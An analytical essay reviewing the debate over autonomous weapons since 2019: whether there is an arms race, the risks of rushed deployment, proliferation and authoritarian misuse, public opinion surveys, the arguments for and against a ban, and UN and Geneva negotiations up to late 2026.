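The case for calling this an arms race is stronger than it was in 2019, because the United States and China are closer to equals in AI, American officials openly cite rivals, and spending on drones is rising very fast. The two countries are in an arms race on the loose definition, but still not on the strict one, which requires abnormal growth on both sides at the same time. The United States has requested an abnormal increase but may not get it, and China's known spending is growing steadily rather than sharply.

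Russia and Ukraine are in the tightest cycle of action and reaction. Each side jams the other's drones and redesigns its own to cope with jamming. Scharre mentions that biologists use "arms race" for this kind of adaptation and counter-adaptation, as between predators and prey. The biological sense fits the war in Ukraine well, but Haner and Garcia ranked peacetime build-ups.

### The danger of haste

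Scharre does consider the competition dangerous. In *Killer Apps* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019), he wrote that the real danger for each country was not falling behind, but that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. He later added a danger on the battlefield. If one army lets machines make decisions because they are faster, its opponent has to do the same or react too late. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage, and both have less control over how a war grows or ends. High-speed trading creates a similar problem in stock markets, where it has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can pause trading, but no one has the authority to pause fighting between two armies.

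Scharre's best example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example supports his worry about skipped tests better than his worry about races, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Armed forces can evidently rush without an arms race, though a race would give them another reason to do so.

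Hegseth takes nearly the opposite position to Scharre. Lawfare quotes him calling military AI a race in which "speed wins" and saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.) He could be right in some cases. A supply program that makes occasional mistakes may be better than none, and an army that spends five years testing a jamming-resistant drone may lose the war before it is ready. Putting speed first is a much worse rule for a weapon that selects its own targets, because the people who bear the risk include civilians who had no part in the decision.

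## Whether autonomous weapons should be banned or regulated

Haner and Garcia wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons by treaty after a public debate, which they thought had hardly begun. According to Díaz, they looked to the EU for leadership because of Washington's "America First" policy. Their doubts about Washington were reasonable, since Axios reported in 2019 that the United States had blocked attempts at the UN to ban the weapons. Their case rests on a list of warnings, some of which have held up much better than others.

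### The dangers

Haner and Garcia expected autonomous weapons to spread because computing power and production were getting cheaper. They thought that armed groups as well as states would soon be able to build them, and that holding anyone accountable would get harder as the number of owners grew.

The obvious objection is that a cheap drone isn't an autonomous weapon, which also needs software that can reliably pick out a target among trees, cars and people. That software takes data and testing, which don't fall in price as fast as motors and cameras do. The evidence so far fits this objection. Drones have spread widely, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have seen only limited use in conflict zones. Those drones could spread quickly too, though, because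 good targeting software costs almost nothing to copy once someone has written it.

The best-known candidate for the first use of an autonomous weapon comes from the civil war in Libya in 2020. The UN panel that investigated the war wrote, as quoted by the website AI Consciousness Tracker, that "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The "or" leaves unclear which kind of weapon was used, and "remotely engaged" suggests a human operator. The panel also wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator. European Student Think Tank's *Towards comprehensive regulation* (2025) treats this passage as a report of autonomous weapons in use, but a drone sent to fixed coordinates would also fit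 the description.

Neither passage says that a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person. Dawes, in *UN fails to agree on killer robot ban as nations pour billions*, writes only that such weapons "may have killed" people for the first time. The report is better evidence that these weapons are spreading than that they act autonomously, because a drone from a country outside the article's top five had reached a civil war under a UN arms embargo.

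Autonomous weapons appeal to terrorists because they let an attacker strike from further away, more precisely and with less risk of capture. Díaz mentions that the Houthis, Islamic State and Boko Haram had already adapted drones. War on the Rocks reports that Islamic State announced a drone division, the "Unmanned Aircraft of the Mujahedeen", and warns that such expertise combined with better AI could produce autonomous weapons. Terrorists who want to kill a crowd also avoid the main technical difficulty armies face, which is building software that can tell a soldier from a farmer.

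However, a piloted drone already offers most of the distance and anonymity of an autonomous one, and armed groups seem to have relied mainly on piloted or pre-programmed drones since 2019. These groups would also ignore a treaty. A ban could still leave them fewer military weapons to buy, steal or copy, but it would do little about commercial drones and freely available software.

The danger from autonomous weapons is clearest in the hands of authoritarian rulers. A dictator needs soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989 and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power. A force of machines would not refuse on moral grounds. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on a political science blog, argues that the debate has neglected this use by concentrating on war. Haner and Garcia connected this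 use with surveillance, citing social credit schemes in about 70 Chinese cities and more than 30 meetings between China and other countries about tools for monitoring and controlling public opinion.

Autonomous weapons could let a government put down its own people without relying on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. There is still no well-documented case of this, and the surveillance evidence shows only that some governments would like more control. Rulers have also rarely lacked people willing to shoot, and the machines need technicians, who can refuse too. But technicians are few and easier to watch than an army, so the worry is serious. A treaty under the Geneva convention might not address it, because the talks there concentrate on the laws of war, and a crackdown on protesters is usually a matter for human rights law.

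Haner and Garcia also feared for the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. Voters who could die in a war have a reason to oppose it. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that these weapons dramatically lower the human, financial and political cost of using force, and *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) also warns that wars will be easier to start when fewer soldiers are at risk. Sauer and Schornig (2020) go further in *Killer drones*, arguing that the interests and norms that are supposed to make democracies peaceful also make unmanned weapons especially appealing to them, and can make them belligerent.

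I find this the weakest of the dangers as Haner and Garcia present it. The democratic peace concerns wars between democracies, and making force easier to use seems more likely to encourage wars against other kinds of government. Much of the reduction in risk to a country's own troops also came before autonomy. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and remotely piloted drones already keep their pilots out of danger. Autonomy adds scale, since a government could run a large campaign without training a pilot for each aircraft. The broader claim that democracies will use force more readily is plausible, but it is hard to test because governments have many reasons for going to war.

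The last worry is faulty software. Díaz reports that 85% of AI projects were expected to contain errors caused by algorithms or by biases in the data or the programmers. The figure probably comes from a 2018 forecast by the consultancy Gartner about AI projects in general, so it doesn't estimate how often a weapon would fail. The concern is still sound, because facial recognition has worked worse on some minorities, and a false match by a weapon could kill someone.

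Human soldiers are also biased and make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between their error rates and those of autonomous weapons. Autonomy has an advantage against hacking, because a drone without a radio link has no link for the enemy to jam or take over. But the enemy can try to fool its classifier, for example with decoys. I worry most that a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of weapons at once, unlike a tired soldier's mistake. Armies could reduce this risk if they took the time to test the software.

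### Public opinion

The 61% opposition that Haner and Garcia cited comes from Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019), a survey for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In late 2018 Ipsos asked 18,795 adults online how they felt about the use in war of weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. Another 22% were in favour and 17% were unsure. Among opponents, 66% said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

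The survey question's wording was fairly neutral, though it mentioned no possible benefit and the sponsors wanted a ban. In ten of the countries, including China, India and Russia, the sample was more affluent and connected than the population. The question was also about using the weapons, while Díaz's summary describes opposition to developing them. Some people may want their country to study a weapon but not use it.

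Opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Turkey, at 78%, and was 74% in South Korea. Turkey makes the Kargu-2 and South Korea makes the Super aEgis II, so public opinion evidently did little to stop their production. In India, 50% were in favour.

Ipsos got the same 61% when it repeated the question in 28 countries two years later (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). Almost three in four people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

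Newer polls also show opposition, but it is narrower than the 61% might suggest. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), asking about six military uses of AI that differed in whether they were lethal and how autonomous they were. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but people were much more tolerant of the other uses. In the United States, ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found that 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions on lethal force. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that only 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred researching them without deploying them.

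Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% of Americans surveyed by Gallup opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries had built them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Many people apparently oppose the weapons only as long as rivals don't have them. This is an argument for a treaty that binds every country, but it also suggests that public support would fall if Russia or China stayed out.

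### The case against a ban

Some opponents of a ban think autonomous weapons could save civilians because machines don't feel the fear, anger and exhaustion that lead soldiers to commit atrocities. A machine can also hold its fire until the target is clearly identified, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it. GIGA, a German research institute, reports the argument that the weapons could reduce atrocities by removing decisions made under stress, and could also save soldiers' lives.

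A good reply to this, published on Duck of Minerva, is that more war crimes come from state policy, and fewer from the failings of individual soldiers, than this argument assumes. A machine would carry out an unlawful order without hesitation. The journalist Zack Beauchamp answered that this may be true of dictatorships but that liberal democracies are different. He has a point, but a treaty has to cover both kinds of government, and weapons that make a careful army more careful could make a brutal one worse. The claim about civilians is most convincing where there are few of them, such as at sea, and least convincing in a city, where a fighter may look like anyone else.

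Another argument is that existing law is enough, because the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that some states therefore want the Geneva experts to clarify how the law applies instead of negotiating a new instrument.

Governments disagree about what existing law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross think it already demands human control and judgment, while the United States considers these useful ways to comply with the law but not legal duties in themselves. Austria may therefore consider a commander who launches a weapon he cannot supervise to be breaking the law, while the United States may not. New rules could settle that disagreement. Garcia raised a related problem in a 2023 interview with Northeastern Global News, asking who would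 be responsible once "a robot or a software" enters the equation. The 2019 guiding principles support holding the commander responsible, but it is hard to convict someone of a crime that he neither intended nor could foresee.

Defining autonomous weapons is a more practical obstacle, because each government has an interest in a definition that leaves out its own weapons. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments in Geneva over single words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description, while most states feared this would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted a weapon to count only if it identifies targets as well as selecting and attacking them, since otherwise the rules might cover guided missiles. Most others thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

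Verification is harder still. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a software update could make a supervised gun autonomous overnight without any visible change. Treaty supporters can reply that governments have banned weapons without strong verification before. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a large scale. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent, but armies had little need to blind people and could still use lasers for other purposes. They badly want autonomy, partly so that weapons can keep working when communications are jammed.

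These objections are strong against a ban on every weapon that meets the definition, which would include missile defences that have protected ships for decades, but weaker against narrower rules. Many governments now favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. SIPRI (2025) warns that the public debate falsely looks like a choice between negotiating a binding treaty or not, when governments' positions are more nuanced. Transformer similarly criticises a "ban or bust" mentality. I think the two-tier approach is clearly better than a complete ban. It wouldn't solve verification, but states would have more reason to follow rules that let them keep the defences they rely on.

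Garcia seems to have moved in this direction. *World leaders want to rein in military AI applications*, a Northeastern Global News report on a summit she attended in Seoul in September 2024, describes a campaign to keep humans "in the loop", "as opposed to outright banning the technology". The reporter drew that contrast, and Garcia still complained in the same piece about ideas that were "delaying the process of a new treaty". A year earlier she had called for treaties and specific technology bans. She has probably changed her emphasis more than her aim, because a binding requirement for human control would itself ban any weapon that no human controls. Haner has published nothing that shows whether he shares her views.

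### Negotiations from 2019 to 2026

No treaty followed the eleven guiding principles of 2019, and governments failed to agree on a ban at the convention's review conference in December 2021. Fortune (2021) reported that some campaigners saw the failure as an opportunity to take the issue to a forum where a handful of states couldn't block it.

In December 2023, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. It led to a report in which Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to agree on a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In May 2025, 96 states attended talks in New York, where they could discuss policing and the spread of weapons to armed groups as well as the laws of war. That December, the Assembly passed its third resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for the previous year's text, joined Russia,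 Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against. China abstained. Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so the votes mainly show the level of support.

South Korea and the Netherlands started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, held first in The Hague in 2023 and then in Seoul. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action", which calls for human control and respect for international law. The blueprint is voluntary and covers military AI in general, which made it easier to endorse.

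The Geneva experts finished three years of work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that their text describes the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text, and the final version dropped references to design and development, to ethics, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the laws of war, which leaves out most of what Haner and Garcia feared from authoritarian rulers. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128).

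The convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. On 21 November 2026 its members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News reports that they did not commit to the binding rules that Guterres and many countries wanted, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the outcome as a failure because Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed negatively.

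I think it is a small step forward. Experts who had spent three years on "elements" of an instrument must now draft one, but any member can still reject the result in 2028. Creutz (2026), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, says the great powers are reluctant because they want to avoid restrictions during a period of rivalry, and that may not change by 2028.

Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty without the objectors, as other governments did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Both treaties made the weapons they ban less acceptable, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty since Russia's invasion of Ukraine because they want mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would face the same pressure.

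When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover sentry guns or attack drones, so the United States and China could both keep to it and still build the weapons that Haner and Garcia wanted to ban.

### Europe's part

The EU has come closer to the diplomatic role that Haner and Garcia wanted for it than to the military dominance they thought possible. Individual member states have provided most of the leadership. Austria sponsored all three General Assembly resolutions, and a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, chaired the group of experts in Geneva. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries that proposed negotiations before the November conference, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

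The EU as a whole has been less united. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 states that were ready to move towards negotiations. Only 15 of the EU's 27 members signed it, though these included France and Germany, which both have large arms industries. Poland, Romania and the Baltic states did not sign, and Poland was the only EU member to abstain on that year's Assembly resolution. Countries that fear a Russian attack may not want to give up a weapon that Russia is likely to keep. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also exempts military systems, so the EU has no binding AI rules for weapons to offer as a model.
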